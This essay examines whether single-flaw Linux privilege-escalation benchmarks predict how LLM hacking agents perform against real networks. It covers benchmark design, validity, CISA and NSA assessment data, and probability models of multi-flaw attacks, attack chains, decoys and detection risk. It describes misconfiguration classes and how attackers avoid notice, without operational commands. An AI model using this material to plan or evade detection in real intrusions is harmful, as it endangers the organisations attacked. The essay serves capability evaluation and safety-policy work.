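# Do Tests on Single-Vulnerability Machines Predict How AI Performs Against Real Systems?

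## Single-flaw test machines and the question of prediction

AI models that can run commands on a computer can also attack one, and AI companies, governments and academics test how well they do it. One common test gives the model an ordinary user's account on a purpose-built computer that is secure except for one deliberately planted weakness, which the model must find and use to take full control. Testers calculate a success rate across a set of these single-flaw machines. Most people who read that rate want to know what the model could do to a production system, meaning a computer or network that an organisation uses daily, with real users, data and defences. How well the rate predicts this depends on how the test works and on what readers mean by "predict".

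These machines test privilege escalation, which means gaining more rights on a computer than its owner granted. An ordinary account lets its user change their own files and run everyday programs. The administrator account, called "root" on Linux (the operating system that many servers run), lets its user read every file, install any software and alter any other account. Many settings keep ordinary users from getting administrator rights, and people sometimes get those settings wrong. For example, an administrator might let a colleague run one maintenance program with full rights, without noticing that it can start other programs with the same rights. Someone might also leave the administrator's password in a text file. A weakness that comes from how a system is set up, rather than from a bug in its software, is called a misconfiguration.

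Attackers usually reach privilege escalation after they are inside a system. Probst, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, list some of the ways an attacker can get an ordinary account: a phishing email, a hijacked account that belongs to a program, a password reused from an older breach, or a malicious employee. A test of privilege escalation leaves out the earlier break-in and any later spread to other computers.

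### Twelve machines, one flaw each

*LLMs as Hackers* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2023) introduced the benchmark that best illustrates the method. The paper first appeared online in October 2023, and a journal accepted a revised version in October 2025. The benchmark has 12 virtual machines (simulated computers that run as programs inside a real one), all with the same standard version of Linux.

| Class of flaw | The set-up error | Machines |
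|---|---|---|
| Over-generous permissions | The ordinary account may run some or all programs with administrator rights | 3 |
| Exposed or weak passwords and keys | The administrator's password is trivial, shared with the ordinary account or readable in a file, or a stored key opens the administrator account | 6 |
| Scheduled tasks | The computer regularly runs a job with administrator rights, and the ordinary account can change files that the job uses | 2 |
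| Privileged groups | The ordinary account belongs to a group that controls software with administrator-level reach | 1 |

For each run, a script creates a new machine, plants the flaw and sets up the ordinary account. A scaffold, the software around a model that lets it run commands and work in a loop, then connects the model to the machine. In each step, the model proposes a command, and the scaffold runs it and returns the output. The run ends when the model gains administrator access or has used 60 steps (120 in one experiment on the effect of giving a model more working memory). The script then destroys the machine so that nothing carries over to the next run. Only administrator access counts as success. If a model finds the right weakness but gets the command wrong, this is noted in the records but earns no credit.

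The machines also come with optional hints. Human testers often work through checklists of common weaknesses, and a hint imitates one line of a checklist by pointing to a class of flaw. Some hints reveal much more. The one for the privileged-group machine states that the account has the risky right, so the AI only has to exploit it. Scores with and without hints therefore measure rather different things.

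Later teams used the same machines but changed the rules. Probst and colleagues allowed 40 steps, ran each machine three times and counted it as solved if any of the three attempts worked. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, ran each machine ten times and reported mainly the share of attempts that succeeded within 20 steps. A model with a one-in-three chance on every attempt at every machine would have an expected score of 33% when counted per attempt, but 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, when counted as best of three. Readers therefore need to know how a success rate was counted before they can judge whether it carries over to real systems.

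### Why the designers wanted a single flaw

The benchmark replaced a machine with many flaws. In *Getting pwn'd by AI*, Happe and Cito (2023) had connected a model to that machine, lin.security, which is used to train human testers. Its maker, in.security, describes it as a single computer with a number of deliberate routes to administrator access, ranging from fairly easy to intermediate. The model regularly gained that access, mostly through overly generous permissions but also frequently through poorly protected user accounts.

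Letting a model attack a machine with several flaws was a striking demonstration in 2023 but not much use as a measurement. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, a review of 19 papers in the field, explain that they moved to single-flaw machines because the models always took the same simple paths. If a model never exploits a scheduled task, it may be unable to, or it may never have needed to because an easier flaw was available. When the scheduled task is the only flaw, the run shows whether the model can exploit it.

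Results are also harder to score on a machine with many flaws, because the makers of training machines often do not document every attack route. In the same review, Happe and Cito give the example of a practice network with dozens of possible attack paths and no authoritative list of them. An evaluator can count the accounts and computers the model compromised, but cannot calculate what share of the weaknesses it found. With twelve machines that have one known flaw each, the evaluator can report how many of the twelve flaws the model found.

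*Got Root?* (Happe and Cito, 2024), the benchmark's design paper, requires each machine to have "exactly a single vulnerability or attack path." Happe and Cito considered existing capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, security exercises that a player solves by finding a hidden string that proves the break-in. Most of those machines have several flaws, which makes the results for any one class of vulnerability less clear. Many also run on a training company's servers, where they change over time and outside researchers cannot control them. The new machines had to run locally, without internet access, and with their full build instructions open to anyone.

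Happe and Cito drew the flaws from the privilege escalation courses of two training platforms, TryHackMe and HackTheBox. They concentrated on misconfigurations because human testers tend to search for those by hand, while tools already spot outdated software. They left out flaws in the kernel (the core of the operating system), partly because existing tools cover them and partly because kernel attacks tend to make the machine unstable. They also left out password files that anyone can overwrite, because these have become rare. Their first list had 13 cases. The journal version dropped two variants of the scheduled-task flaw and added a case with a password in a settings file, leaving 12.

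Happe and colleagues also chose the machines' difficulty deliberately. We learn little from a test that everybody passes or everybody fails, so they checked the machines against existing automated tools, which solved few of them, and a professional tester with seven years' experience, who solved most. This is a sensible way to design a test, but the mix of 12 flaws reflects a syllabus and was not drawn at random from the computers of real organisations.

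Two professional penetration testers (people who attack systems with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses) looked over the selection and, according to the design paper, thought it "representative of typical CTF challenges". Two years later, Normann and colleagues cited the same consultation but wrote only that two professionals judged the selection representative, without saying what it represented. Someone who reads only the later account could easily think it meant real computers.

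The benchmark's stated purpose was to find out which classes of flaw a human or automated attacker can handle. Forecasting break-ins is not among the design paper's requirements. A test meant to forecast them would need to let the attacker take the easiest route, as a real intruder can, but the benchmark exists to stop models from doing so.

### Construct validity and external validity

Researchers who study tests use two terms to describe how well a score supports a conclusion. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. External validity is the degree to which its results hold outside the test.

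The first idea, construct validity, comes from psychology, where Cronbach and Meehl formalised it in 1955 for attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that length has an agreed measure but "mathematical ability" does not, so a benchmark's makers should justify the claim that their questions measure it. The paper cites a review in which a little under half of the benchmarks had no reported justification or evidence of this kind.

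A privilege escalation test has a clear outcome, since a model either has administrator access at the end or does not, but the ability behind that outcome is less clear. On the benchmark's machine with a password in a settings file, the professional tester got in partly because they recognised the administrator's password from an earlier machine. Their success therefore partly reflected memory of the previous exercise. Happe and colleagues flag the result as distorted and recommend a different password on each machine when people take the test.

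Models may have seen the test machines in their training data. The designers built the machines from scratch to prevent this, but then published them. Probst and colleagues note that by 2026 the machines were older than the training cut-off of every model in their experiment. Normann and colleagues trained their own model on generated machines that shared none of the benchmark's passwords, file locations or programs, but they could not take the same precaution with the commercial models they compared it with.

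One way to check construct validity is to see whether a test agrees with other tests of the same thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) does this for 56 benchmarks and 53 models by comparing how each benchmark ranks the models. One measure from a social bias test ranked the models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests, which suggests that it measured reasoning. The paper acknowledges that agreement is limited evidence, because few benchmarks have had their validity checked and two that agree may share a fault. Two security tests that use planted flaws could rank models identically, yet both could be poor predictors of how those models perform against a company network.

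External validity is the more direct concern here. Even if the 12 machines measure skill at single-machine privilege escalation perfectly, that skill might be of little use in a company where alarms go off at the second command, or where the target is three computers away. Happe and Cito acknowledge in their review that the wish for repeatable results pushes designers towards small, clean, separate test cases, while real attacks are messy and made of steps that depend on one another. They file this under construct validity, which they define by closeness to practitioners' real work, but in the terms used here it is mostly a matter of external validity. The threats-to-validity section of the journal paper on the 12 machines covers the choice of flaws and models, the measures and leakage into training data, but does not discuss production systems.

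Settling the question would require evidence of predictive validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines as whether a score predicts performance in real-world deployment. Establishing it takes both a test score and a result from the field.

### Three things "predict" can mean

Two people can agree on all the facts about a test and still disagree on whether it predicts anything, because they have different claims in mind. Let *t* be a model's success rate in the test and *f* its success rate against a stated population of real systems from a stated starting point.

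A claim about *level* is that the success rate on real systems, *f*, roughly equals the success rate on test machines, *t*. If so, a model that takes control of half the test machines would take control of about half the real systems.

This is the most demanding claim, and a different mix of flaws is enough to make it fail. A model that could exploit every permission flaw and the privileged-group flaw, but nothing else, would solve 4 of the 12 machines, or 33%. At an organisation whose computers also had exactly one flaw each, nine in ten of them permission errors and the rest exposed passwords, it would succeed on 90%. If those proportions were swapped, it would succeed on 10%, even though its ability and everything else about the machines stayed the same. This problem affects results broken down by class less than it affects the total, since an evaluator who knows an organisation's typical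 mistakes can reweight them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues on similar grounds for publishing results item by item, because without them nobody can tell what drives a score.

People do make claims, sometimes in passing, that assume a model will perform as well on real systems as on test machines. Happe and colleagues compare the cost of each machine a model solved with the cost of a human tester, at $53 an hour in salary or $159 an hour as billed to a client. They conclude that one set-up suits both companies that need a penetration test and testing firms that want to replace staff. That conclusion holds only if the success rate and the cost per success carry over to a client's computers. A security team that relied on it could leave vulnerabilities unfixed because the model missed them.

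A weaker claim is that the tests predict *ranking*: if model A beats model B in the test, A also beats B in the field, even if the success rates differ widely. If two models score 40% and 80% on test machines but 4% and 8% against real companies, the test has predicted their ranking but greatly overstated their success rates. A security team needs a correct ranking to choose a model for its own testing, and a government institute needs one to track whether each generation of models is more dangerous than the last. Twelve machines may be too few to establish a ranking. Probst and colleagues, citing the benchmark's size, limit their claims to "mechanisms and relative behavior rather than leaderboard standing".

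Some faults distort models' scores more than their rankings. If every model saw the machines in training to the same degree, all the scores rise, but the order may survive. Having few machines does more harm to rankings because each machine is worth 8.3 percentage points. When each model gets a single attempt, luck on one machine can reverse the order of two models with similar scores. Once every model solves every machine, the test no longer produces a ranking that could carry over to real systems.

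A *threshold* claim is that passing the test signals a real-world ability: if *t* is at least some pass mark, then *f* is high enough to matter. Such a claim can still be useful when the test can no longer rank AI systems, because it needs only a pass or a fail. It depends heavily on how the pass mark compares with real-world difficulty, and *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) warns that real-world problems may differ in difficulty from benchmark problems in the same field.

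AI companies and government institutes mostly want to know whether a model's abilities have crossed a threshold. Several companies have published safety policies that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, and hacking is one of the abilities they watch. Institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models and advise governments. A wrong inference from a test can cause harm in either direction. If models pass but lack the real ability, a company restricts a useful product, defenders lose access to a tool, and officials focus on the wrong threat. If models fail but have the ability, perhaps because real networks offer easier routes than the test did, a company may release a model capable of real attacks without the safeguards its own policy would have required.

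## How production systems differ from test machines

An AI's score on a test machine predicts how it will perform against a production system only if the two systems are alike in the ways that matter to an attacker. They differ in many ways, some of which make a real network harder to attack and others easier. Most of what we know about these differences comes from security testers' accounts of their work, official assessments of real organisations and records of breaches.

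### What the test environments have in common

The 19 papers that Happe and Cito reviewed in 2025 used 18 testbeds (environments built for testing). All but two of the papers tested models on single computers, and those two used simulated networks of several machines. A third team also built a network, but each of its tasks involved only one machine.

None of the reviewed testbeds had an active opponent. They all used one common format from security competitions, a set of separate, undefended challenges. In the other common format, each team defends its own network while attacking the others.

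Most teams also ran few trials. Among the 14 evaluations that stated a number, the median was five runs per model, the highest was ten, and two teams ran each model only once. A model that succeeds at a task one time in five would fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so five failures are weak evidence that a model cannot do the task. Teams that limited the number of steps allowed between 15 and 60. These limits can make a test harder than a real attack, because a patient attacker could keep going.

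Happe and Cito recommend building messy, multi-step environments, despite the appeal of clean, repeatable cases. Their review stops at May 2025, so it does not cover later experiments with simulated networks and defenders.

### What testers find in real networks

For *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed 12 professional testers, mostly from Central Europe, with nine years' experience on average. Of the jobs the testers described, the internal network test most resembles a privilege escalation test. The client gives the testers access inside the network (an "assumed breach"), and they try to reach sensitive data or gain more rights. One or two people spend seven to ten days working on the production network. Their main target is usually Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and permissions. Whoever gains administrator rights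 over it controls the whole network.

Two US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), have a much larger record from testing the defences of government bodies and companies. CISA's teams alone had assessed more than 1,000 separate network areas by October 2023. That month, NSA and CISA (2023) published the ten misconfigurations they found most often in large organisations. The list includes unchanged default settings, accounts with too many rights, weak or exposed passwords, missing updates and poor monitoring. The agencies did not rank the ten or say how often each occurred, and many of the assessments covered Windows networks.

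CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024) gives percentages for the techniques that worked in 145 assessments. CISA calls them success rates, but they add up to roughly 100% within each stage of an attack, so they are better read as shares of the successes at that stage. The largest share for privilege escalation, about 45%, evidently belongs to valid accounts, where testers obtained working login details for an account that already had the rights they wanted. Valid accounts also led in fiscal 2020, with 37.5%, according to Dark Reading's *CISA Analysis Reveals Successful Attack Techniques of FY 2020*.

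The other classes of flaw in the 12-machine benchmark are rare in CISA's data. Scheduled tasks account for 1.33% of CISA's privilege escalations, and the Linux feature behind the benchmark's over-generous permissions accounts for 0.44%. These percentages are consistent with three cases and one case out of 226 recorded successes. In the benchmark, these two classes make up five of the twelve machines.

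Half the benchmark's machines involve passwords or keys, which fits the CISA record fairly well, but a model's total score also gives a lot of weight to flaws that CISA's teams rarely used. This comparison is rough, because the benchmark covers only Linux and CISA's figures depend on what its testers chose to try as well as which weaknesses were present.

### Several flaws, old software and attack chains

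A production system can have several flaws at once, and an attacker needs only one that works. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* describes a yearly study of breaches by Verizon, a telecoms company. The study found that in 2025 the median organisation had to patch 16 vulnerabilities from CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, up from 11 in 2024. The study's roughly 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26% of such flaws, and the median time to a full fix was 43 days.

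More open flaws make attacks easier, but Verizon counted flaws across whole organisations, some with thousands of computers, and 16 flaws in a year may not all be open at once. We therefore cannot tell from these figures whether a typical computer has several routes to administrator control.

Old software usually helps the attacker too. NSA and CISA's teams frequently found versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supports, without fixes for critical flaws from 2017 and 2008. Attackers have had years to publish working exploits for flaws like these, and models have had plenty of chances to learn them. Happe and Cito's review points out that several teams tested models only on vulnerabilities that became public after training ended, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. Such tests can miss the attacker's advantage because they leave out older techniques that still work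 on corporate networks. Industrial control systems are an exception because they often use proprietary protocols, which the testers Happe and Cito interviewed frequently ran out of time to decode.

Real attacks also tend to run across several machines as an attack chain, in which each step depends on the success of the one before. CISA (2023) compiled a sample attack path from its fiscal 2021 assessments. It has eleven stages, from first entry to the removal of data, and privilege escalation is the fourth. An attacker who excels at that stage but cannot reach the next computer controls only one. In assumed-breach tests, practitioners commonly combine minor weaknesses that would not be enough alone. A testbed that turns each step into a separate task can show whether a model can complete every step, but not whether it would have thought of the sequence.

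Chains therefore make attacks harder, though real networks often contain shortcuts. Several routes may lead to the same account, so one failed step doesn't necessarily end the attack. Two of the interviewed testers said they could often collect a network-wide administrator's credentials in the first phase of an assignment. NSA and CISA describe a team that tricked an employee into running malicious software. The employee's account happened to have administrator rights, so the team didn't need the skill that a privilege escalation test measures. It controlled the entire Windows domain (the group of computers and accounts managed together) in less than a business day.

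### Decoys, dead ends and systems with no way in

A single-flaw machine is a standard installation with one thing changed, so anything that looks odd is probably the flaw. A server that has been in use for years has many oddities, such as home-made scripts, strange permissions and forgotten files, and most of them are harmless. The testers Happe and Cito interviewed deal with this constantly. When they send a website a manipulated request and get an error, the cause might be a vulnerability, a filter working correctly, or a bug that can't be exploited. They have to guess which it is, and the guess determines what they try next. They also search shared folders mostly by hand, because which files are useful depends on the company.

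Some dead ends are traps, such as fake login details that defenders leave where an intruder will find them. No employee has a reason to use them, so any attempt to log in with them sets off an alarm. The interview study reported in 2023 that clients were beginning to install such decoys. A model that tries every password it finds would do well on the test machines but would set off the alarm on a system with decoys. Decoys and oddities both make attacks harder, but the evidence is thin because the study does not report how many clients had decoys or how often testers fell for them.

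A real system may also have no way in that the attacker could find in the time available. A test machine always has a solution, so there is always a reason to keep trying. A real attacker has to decide when to give up, and a test made only of solvable machines cannot measure that judgement. We also do not know how often real systems withstand attacks. CISA's percentages cover techniques that worked, and neither they nor the joint list of misconfigurations includes the number of assessments in which the testers failed.

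The lack of a guaranteed way in matters most to an attacker who wants one particular organisation. An attacker who will take any victim loses little time on a secure target and can move on, as many criminals do. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports CISA's finding that most compromises in fiscal 2024 and 2025 came from opportunistic criminals who scanned the internet for exposed, known flaws. The difference therefore matters less when evaluating whether a model could break into *some* organisation than whether it could break into a given bank.

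### Users, unreliable exploits and crashes

Nobody logs in to a test machine, and apart from a few scheduled jobs, nothing happens on it unless the model causes it. On a production network, people and programs are active all the time, and an intruder can use their activity in an attack. If an administrator logs in to a computer that an intruder already controls, the intruder can steal the administrator's credentials. An intruder can also trick other computers into sending encoded passwords. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), an overview of breaches investigated by Google's security firm Mandiant, describes espionage groups that capture readable passwords as they pass through compromised network equipment.

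Background activity therefore tends to make attacks easier, at least for an attacker who can wait for the right moment, which a model limited to 60 steps may not be able to do. Activity also helps attackers hide. Red teams, groups of testers who imitate a determined intruder and try to avoid notice, study how a company normally works and then make their attacks look like ordinary traffic. Happe and Cito argue in their review that leaving all this out distorts test results, but they do not measure by how much.

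Exploits are another source of uncertainty because attacks on software bugs are often unreliable, whereas the misconfigurations in the 12-machine benchmark work consistently once the model gets the command right. Happe and Cito give the example of EternalBlue, a well-known Windows exploit that has a low chance of success on any attempt and sometimes crashes the target. The attacker can't use a crashed computer to reach others, and someone may investigate the crash. In a test, the researchers can start again with a new machine.

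Professionals take this risk seriously. The interviewed testers considered many automated attacks too "unstable" or too "loud" for the early phases of an assignment, and those who work on industrial systems commonly wait for scheduled downtime. Happe and colleagues mention that Metasploit, a widely used attack toolkit, dropped its automatic exploitation feature in 2011, partly because it damaged systems. Unreliable exploits make real attacks harder, but they matter less to an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, which seems to be the most common way of gaining rights in CISA's assessments.

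### Defenders and the cost of being noticed

Many organisations install endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each machine that watches for suspicious behaviour and can block it. Larger ones also have a security operations centre, a team that monitors alerts and can disconnect a computer or disable an account. Both should make attacks harder, but the records suggest that they often fail. In one case NSA and CISA describe, testers gained deep and lasting access to a large organisation with mature security. Its staff did not detect the testers even when they deliberately acted conspicuously to provoke a response. The agencies called it "a rare finding" for an organisation to have layered defences that can restrict or detect an intruder with a working password.

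Detection is improving but still slow. Kutscher reports that in 2025 organisations found the first signs of an intrusion themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases, up from 43% the year before. The median intrusion went undiscovered for 14 days. Organisations that discovered the intrusion themselves took about nine days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A model that finishes in a few hours would be done long before then. Intruders can also stay on routers and remote-access devices, which typically do not run EDR.

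These figures probably make defenders look worse than they are, because the data come from intrusions that got far enough for Mandiant to investigate. An attack that EDR blocks in its first minute never enters the statistics. So we have good evidence that monitoring often fails, but very little on how often it works.

Ordinary penetration tests often don't show how an attacker would fare against a system's usual defences. Happe and Cito's interviewees said that clients commonly disable firewalls or request rate limits so that testers can work faster. Some also defended turning off anti-virus software, on the grounds that getting past it "takes time not skill". If they are right, anti-virus software delays a competent attacker but does not stop one. Running a model for longer costs little, so the delay might matter even less to a model, unless its repeated attempts lead to its detection.

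An attacker who is noticed can also lose much more than one attempt. A wrong guess on a test machine uses up one step, but on a monitored network it can lock an account, alert the defenders and lose the attacker their foothold. This is why testers on internal networks often start with quiet methods and move to louder ones later. A red-team assignment, which is always covert, takes three or four people 30 days or more. Stealth doesn't account for all of that extra effort, because some of it goes into researching the company and deceiving its staff.

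Common scoring methods leave out the consequences of a failed attempt. Best-of-three scoring, for example, assumes that the attacker can start afresh after each failure, but a real intruder whom the defenders have just thrown out may come back to changed passwords and alert staff. The test will overstate a model's chances most if the model succeeds through trial and error that defenders would notice. It will overstate them less for criminals who want to do damage quickly and do not mind being discovered afterwards.

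### The case for the test machines

Despite these differences, the test machines are worth taking seriously, because practitioners say much of their work is finding known flaws and misconfigurations like the ones in training exercises. The interviewees said they don't have time to look for new software bugs during an internal network test. They also said that skills carried over in both directions between capture-the-flag exercises and work. One interviewee often came across systems at work that they had already seen in an exercise, so they knew how to attack them.

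In its fiscal 2021 assessments, CISA found the same weaknesses at many organisations, and most successful attacks relied on common methods such as phishing and default passwords. Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to basic human and systemic failures. A model that finds a readable password on a test machine and uses it to gain administrator rights has done something that NSA and CISA's teams regularly do on real networks.

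Although people can apply skills from the exercises in real work, a model's scores on them may not predict how it performs against real systems. An experienced tester who learns a technique in an exercise already has a sense of when it is worth trying and when it would be too likely to be detected. The interviewees liked the exercises because focusing on a single vulnerability is an efficient way to learn about it, but solving them does not show that someone can do the whole job. The evidence also comes from 12 people's accounts of themselves, and the specialists in industrial systems among them found the exercises introductory and shallow.

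Exercises can also become outdated. Several web testers said that the kinds of injection flaw common ten years earlier were now rare outside teaching examples. The ways attackers enter networks are changing too. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reported that software vulnerabilities had overtaken stolen credentials as the leading way in, for the first time in the study's 19 years. They accounted for 31% of known entry routes, up from 20% a year earlier. These figures concern the first break-in rather than privilege escalation, and they come from 2025, before the newest AI models. Even so, a benchmark made only of misconfigurations does not measure how well a model exploits software bugs.

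The practitioners' evidence therefore supports the conclusion that a high-scoring model has a skill that real attackers use, but not that it would succeed as often against real organisations as it does on test machines.

### The differences compared

In the table, "strong" means records from many organisations support the point, "moderate" means there are several consistent accounts or partial records, and "weak" means there is little beyond argument or a few interviews.

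| Difference in production systems | Expected effect on an attack | Evidence from practitioners and records |
|---|---|---|
| Different mix of flaws | Depends on which flaws the model can exploit | Moderate: CISA's shares differ from the benchmark's, but many of the networks ran Windows |
| Several flaws at once | Easier | Strong for whole organisations, weak for single computers |
| Legacy software | Easier, except for industrial systems with proprietary protocols | Strong that it is common, weak on how much it helps a model |
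| Chains across machines | Harder, though shortcuts are common | Strong that real attacks take several steps, weak on how much difficulty they add |
| Decoys and harmless oddities | Harder | Weak: a few interviews, no counts |
| No guarantee that a path exists | Harder against a chosen target, little effect if any victim will do | Weak: the records count successes and leave out failed assessments |
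| Background activity and users | Mostly easier for an attacker who can wait | Moderate: several documented techniques, no measured effect |
| Exploits that fail or crash the target | Harder, with little effect on attacks that use stolen passwords | Moderate: consistent accounts from testers |
| EDR and human responders | Harder, by an amount that varies between organisations | Strong that detection often fails or comes late, weak on how often it stops an attack |
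| Cost of being noticed | Harder, especially for trial and error | Moderate: testers plan their work around it, but nobody in these studies measured it |

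## What probability says about systems with several flaws

Practitioners' records rarely show how much each difference between test machines and production systems matters, but simple probability, even with invented round numbers, can show how large each effect might be. These calculations can't forecast any particular attack, but they show which unknowns matter most.

### Several flaws on one machine

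Suppose a model exploits a certain kind of flaw 30% of the time when that flaw is the only one on the machine. Another machine has four such flaws, any one of which gives full control. If the model tries all four, and its success on each is independent of the others, it fails on all of them with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%, and takes control the other 76% of the time. In general, with *k* independent flaws and a chance *p* of exploiting each, the success rate is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

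Independence is a strong assumption, because whatever makes a model fail on one flaw may make it fail on the rest. If the model always exploits either all four flaws or none, its success rate stays at 30%. Most real cases probably lie between this and full independence. For example, a model might have a 50% chance per flaw on half of all machines and a 10% chance on the other half, where the set-up is unfamiliar. It would still average 30% on single-flaw machines, but it would succeed on 64% of four-flaw machines.

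The 12-machine benchmark allows a similar calculation with different classes of flaw. Suppose a model always solves 4 of the 12 machines (33%) and never solves the other 8, and a new machine has three of the twelve flaws, chosen at random. Of the 220 possible sets of three, 56 contain only flaws that the model can't exploit, so it succeeds on 1 − 56/220, or 75%, of such machines. A model that solves 8 of the 12 (67%) succeeds on 98%, because only 4 of the 220 sets contain no flaw it can exploit. A single-flaw score can therefore be far too low as a forecast of success on machines with several flaws.

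This holds only if every set of three flaws is equally likely, the flaws don't interfere with one another, and the model has time to try them all. The benchmark's results cast doubt on the first condition. When Happe and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, no hints and a short working memory, it solved four machines, the three with permission flaws and the one with a privileged group, but none of the six with exposed passwords or keys. An administrator who leaves one password exposed has probably left others, so flaws of the same class may well occur together. On a machine with three password flaws, this model's forecast would be 0% instead of 75%.

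Equal scores can also come from different abilities. GPT-4-Turbo solved 8 of the 12 machines without hints in each of two other set-ups, one in which it kept a running summary of what it knew and one with a much larger working memory. It found a reused password and a password in the command history only with the summary, and exploited a stored key and a scheduled task only with the larger memory. Together the two set-ups solved 10 of the 12, so an attacker who ran both could break into any machine that had three of the benchmark's flaws. The published table gives one outcome per machine, so luck may explain part of the difference.

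Repeated attempts can help one model more than another with the same score. A model could score 33% because it can exploit only four of twelve classes of flaw, or because it has a one-in-three chance of exploiting any flaw. On a machine with three flaws from different classes, one attempt at each gives the first model a 75% chance of exploiting at least one, and the second a 70% chance. With three independent attempts at each flaw, the second model's chance rises to 97%, while the first's stays at 75%.

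### Common flaws and rare ones

Judging by CISA's records, some flaws seem far more common than others, so a score that counts every benchmark machine equally probably weights the flaws wrongly. To forecast a model's success on a randomly chosen real machine, an evaluator needs to know, for each class of flaw *i*, the share of machines that have it, *q*ᵢ, and the model's chance of exploiting it, *p*ᵢ. If the flaws occur independently and the model's successes are also independent, its chance of success is 1 minus the product of (1 − *q*ᵢ*p*ᵢ) over all the classes.

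The weights can reverse a ranking, as this invented example shows.

| | Share of machines with the flaw | Model A's success | Model B's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed passwords | 40% | 20% | 90% |
| Over-generous permissions | 10% | 90% | 20% |
| Scheduled tasks | 2% | 90% | 20% |
| Flat average | | 67% | 43% |
| Success on a random machine | | 18% | 38% |

Model A scores higher on the benchmark, but model B breaks into twice as many machines because it is good at exploiting the common flaw. Raising A's success on either passwords or scheduled tasks by ten percentage points would raise its flat average by the same amount. On random machines, though, the password improvement would add about 3.6 points to A's success, and the scheduled-task improvement less than 0.2.

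In this example, 53% of machines have none of the three flaws, so even a perfect attacker would succeed on only 47%. A single-flaw benchmark doesn't reflect this limit because every machine in it has a flaw.

### Attacks with many steps

When every step of an attack must succeed, the chances of success at each step multiply, so the overall success rate falls quickly as steps are added. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time would complete a 32-step attack only 19% of the time (0.95³²). At 99% per step, it would complete the attack 72.5% of the time. A small improvement in per-step reliability can therefore turn a model that usually fails at long attacks into one that usually succeeds.

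Retries greatly reduce this problem if failures are random. With two independent attempts at each step, a 95% chance of success rises to 99.75%, and the model completes the 32-step attack 92% of the time. But a second attempt won't help if the model fails because it doesn't know how to do something. If half of its failures are of this kind, then even with unlimited retries it would get past each step only 97.5% of the time and complete the attack 44% of the time.

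Alternative routes help the attacker in the same way, but how much they help depends on where they branch. Two separate 32-step routes, each with a 19% chance of success, give the attacker a 35% chance overall. A second option at every step gives 92%, the same as a retry at every step, because the attacker can get past a failed step without starting a new route.

Correlation reduces the benefit of parallel flaws but raises the chance of completing a chain. If the same runs go well at every step, the attack succeeds more often than the product of the steps' success rates. In the extreme case, a model that either succeeds at all 32 steps or fails at all of them would complete the attack 95% of the time. An evaluator who wrongly assumes independence will usually overestimate the benefit of several flaws and underestimate the chance of completing a long chain.

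Counting steps is also a problem. Six of the publications that Happe and Cito reviewed broke their tasks into smaller parts, but the field had no agreed definition of a subtask. If one team counts a single command as a step and another counts the capture of a whole computer, the success rate per step from one test can't be raised to the power of the number of steps in the other. The success rate for each step also has to be conditional on the attacker having completed all the earlier ones. A model that reaches step 20 with a cluttered working memory may do worse there than it would on a fresh machine.

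### False leads and a limited budget

Test machines contain few distractions, so a model can spend most of its steps on the real flaw. On a cluttered machine, it has to divide them among many leads. Suppose it can take 60 steps and needs six to check each lead, so it can check ten. If there are 20 leads that look alike and only one is real, the model reaches the real one 50% of the time. If there are 100, it does so 10% of the time. The chance of a successful attack is the chance of reaching the flaw multiplied by the chance of exploiting it once there.

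Extra flaws partly make up for the clutter. The model reaches at least one real lead 89% of the time when three of 20 leads are real, and 27% of the time when three of 100 are. The odds depend on how many leads are real and how many the model can check within its step limit. Doubling that limit to 120 steps would let it check all 20 leads, so harmless clutter mostly delays an attacker who has plenty of money and time.

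The assumption of six steps per lead is optimistic, because models sometimes pursue a false lead for much longer. In one run, GPT-4-Turbo spent steps 8 to 57 looking for backup scripts in the wrong places, even though it had a hint about a scheduled backup and pages of background material on hacking. If each false lead has a 10% chance of using up all the remaining steps, a model that encounters five before the real flaw has only a 59% chance of getting past all five.

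Step limits affect scores even on clean machines. With the running summary, GPT-4-Turbo solved eight machines (67%), taking between 3 and 54 steps on each. It would have solved five (42%) under the 20-step limit that Normann and colleagues used for their main result, and seven (58%) under the 40-step limit that Probst and colleagues used.

Some decoys are traps that set off an alarm, and a larger budget doesn't help against those. Suppose a machine has *r* real leads and *t* traps, the attacker can't tell them apart, and touching any trap ends the attack. If the attacker can exploit any real lead they find, they win by reaching one before a trap, which happens with probability *r*/(*r* + *t*). With one real flaw and three traps, that probability is 25%, however many harmless oddities the machine also has. A skilled attacker will do better by recognising traps, but a benchmark without traps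 can't show whether a model has that skill.

### The risk of being stopped

A similar calculation applies to defenders. If each action carries a 1% chance that someone or something stops the attack, the attacker has a 55% chance of still being active after 60 actions (0.99⁶⁰). At 5% per action, that chance falls to about 5%.

Speed therefore matters much more on a monitored system than on a test machine. A 1% risk of detection per step would reduce GPT-4-Turbo's eight successes with the running summary to an expected 6.8, and a 5% risk would reduce them to 4.3. Most of the remaining successes would be runs that took only three or four steps. Two models with the same score could fare very differently if one usually needs 50 steps and the other far fewer, so evaluators should publish the number of steps as well as the success rate.

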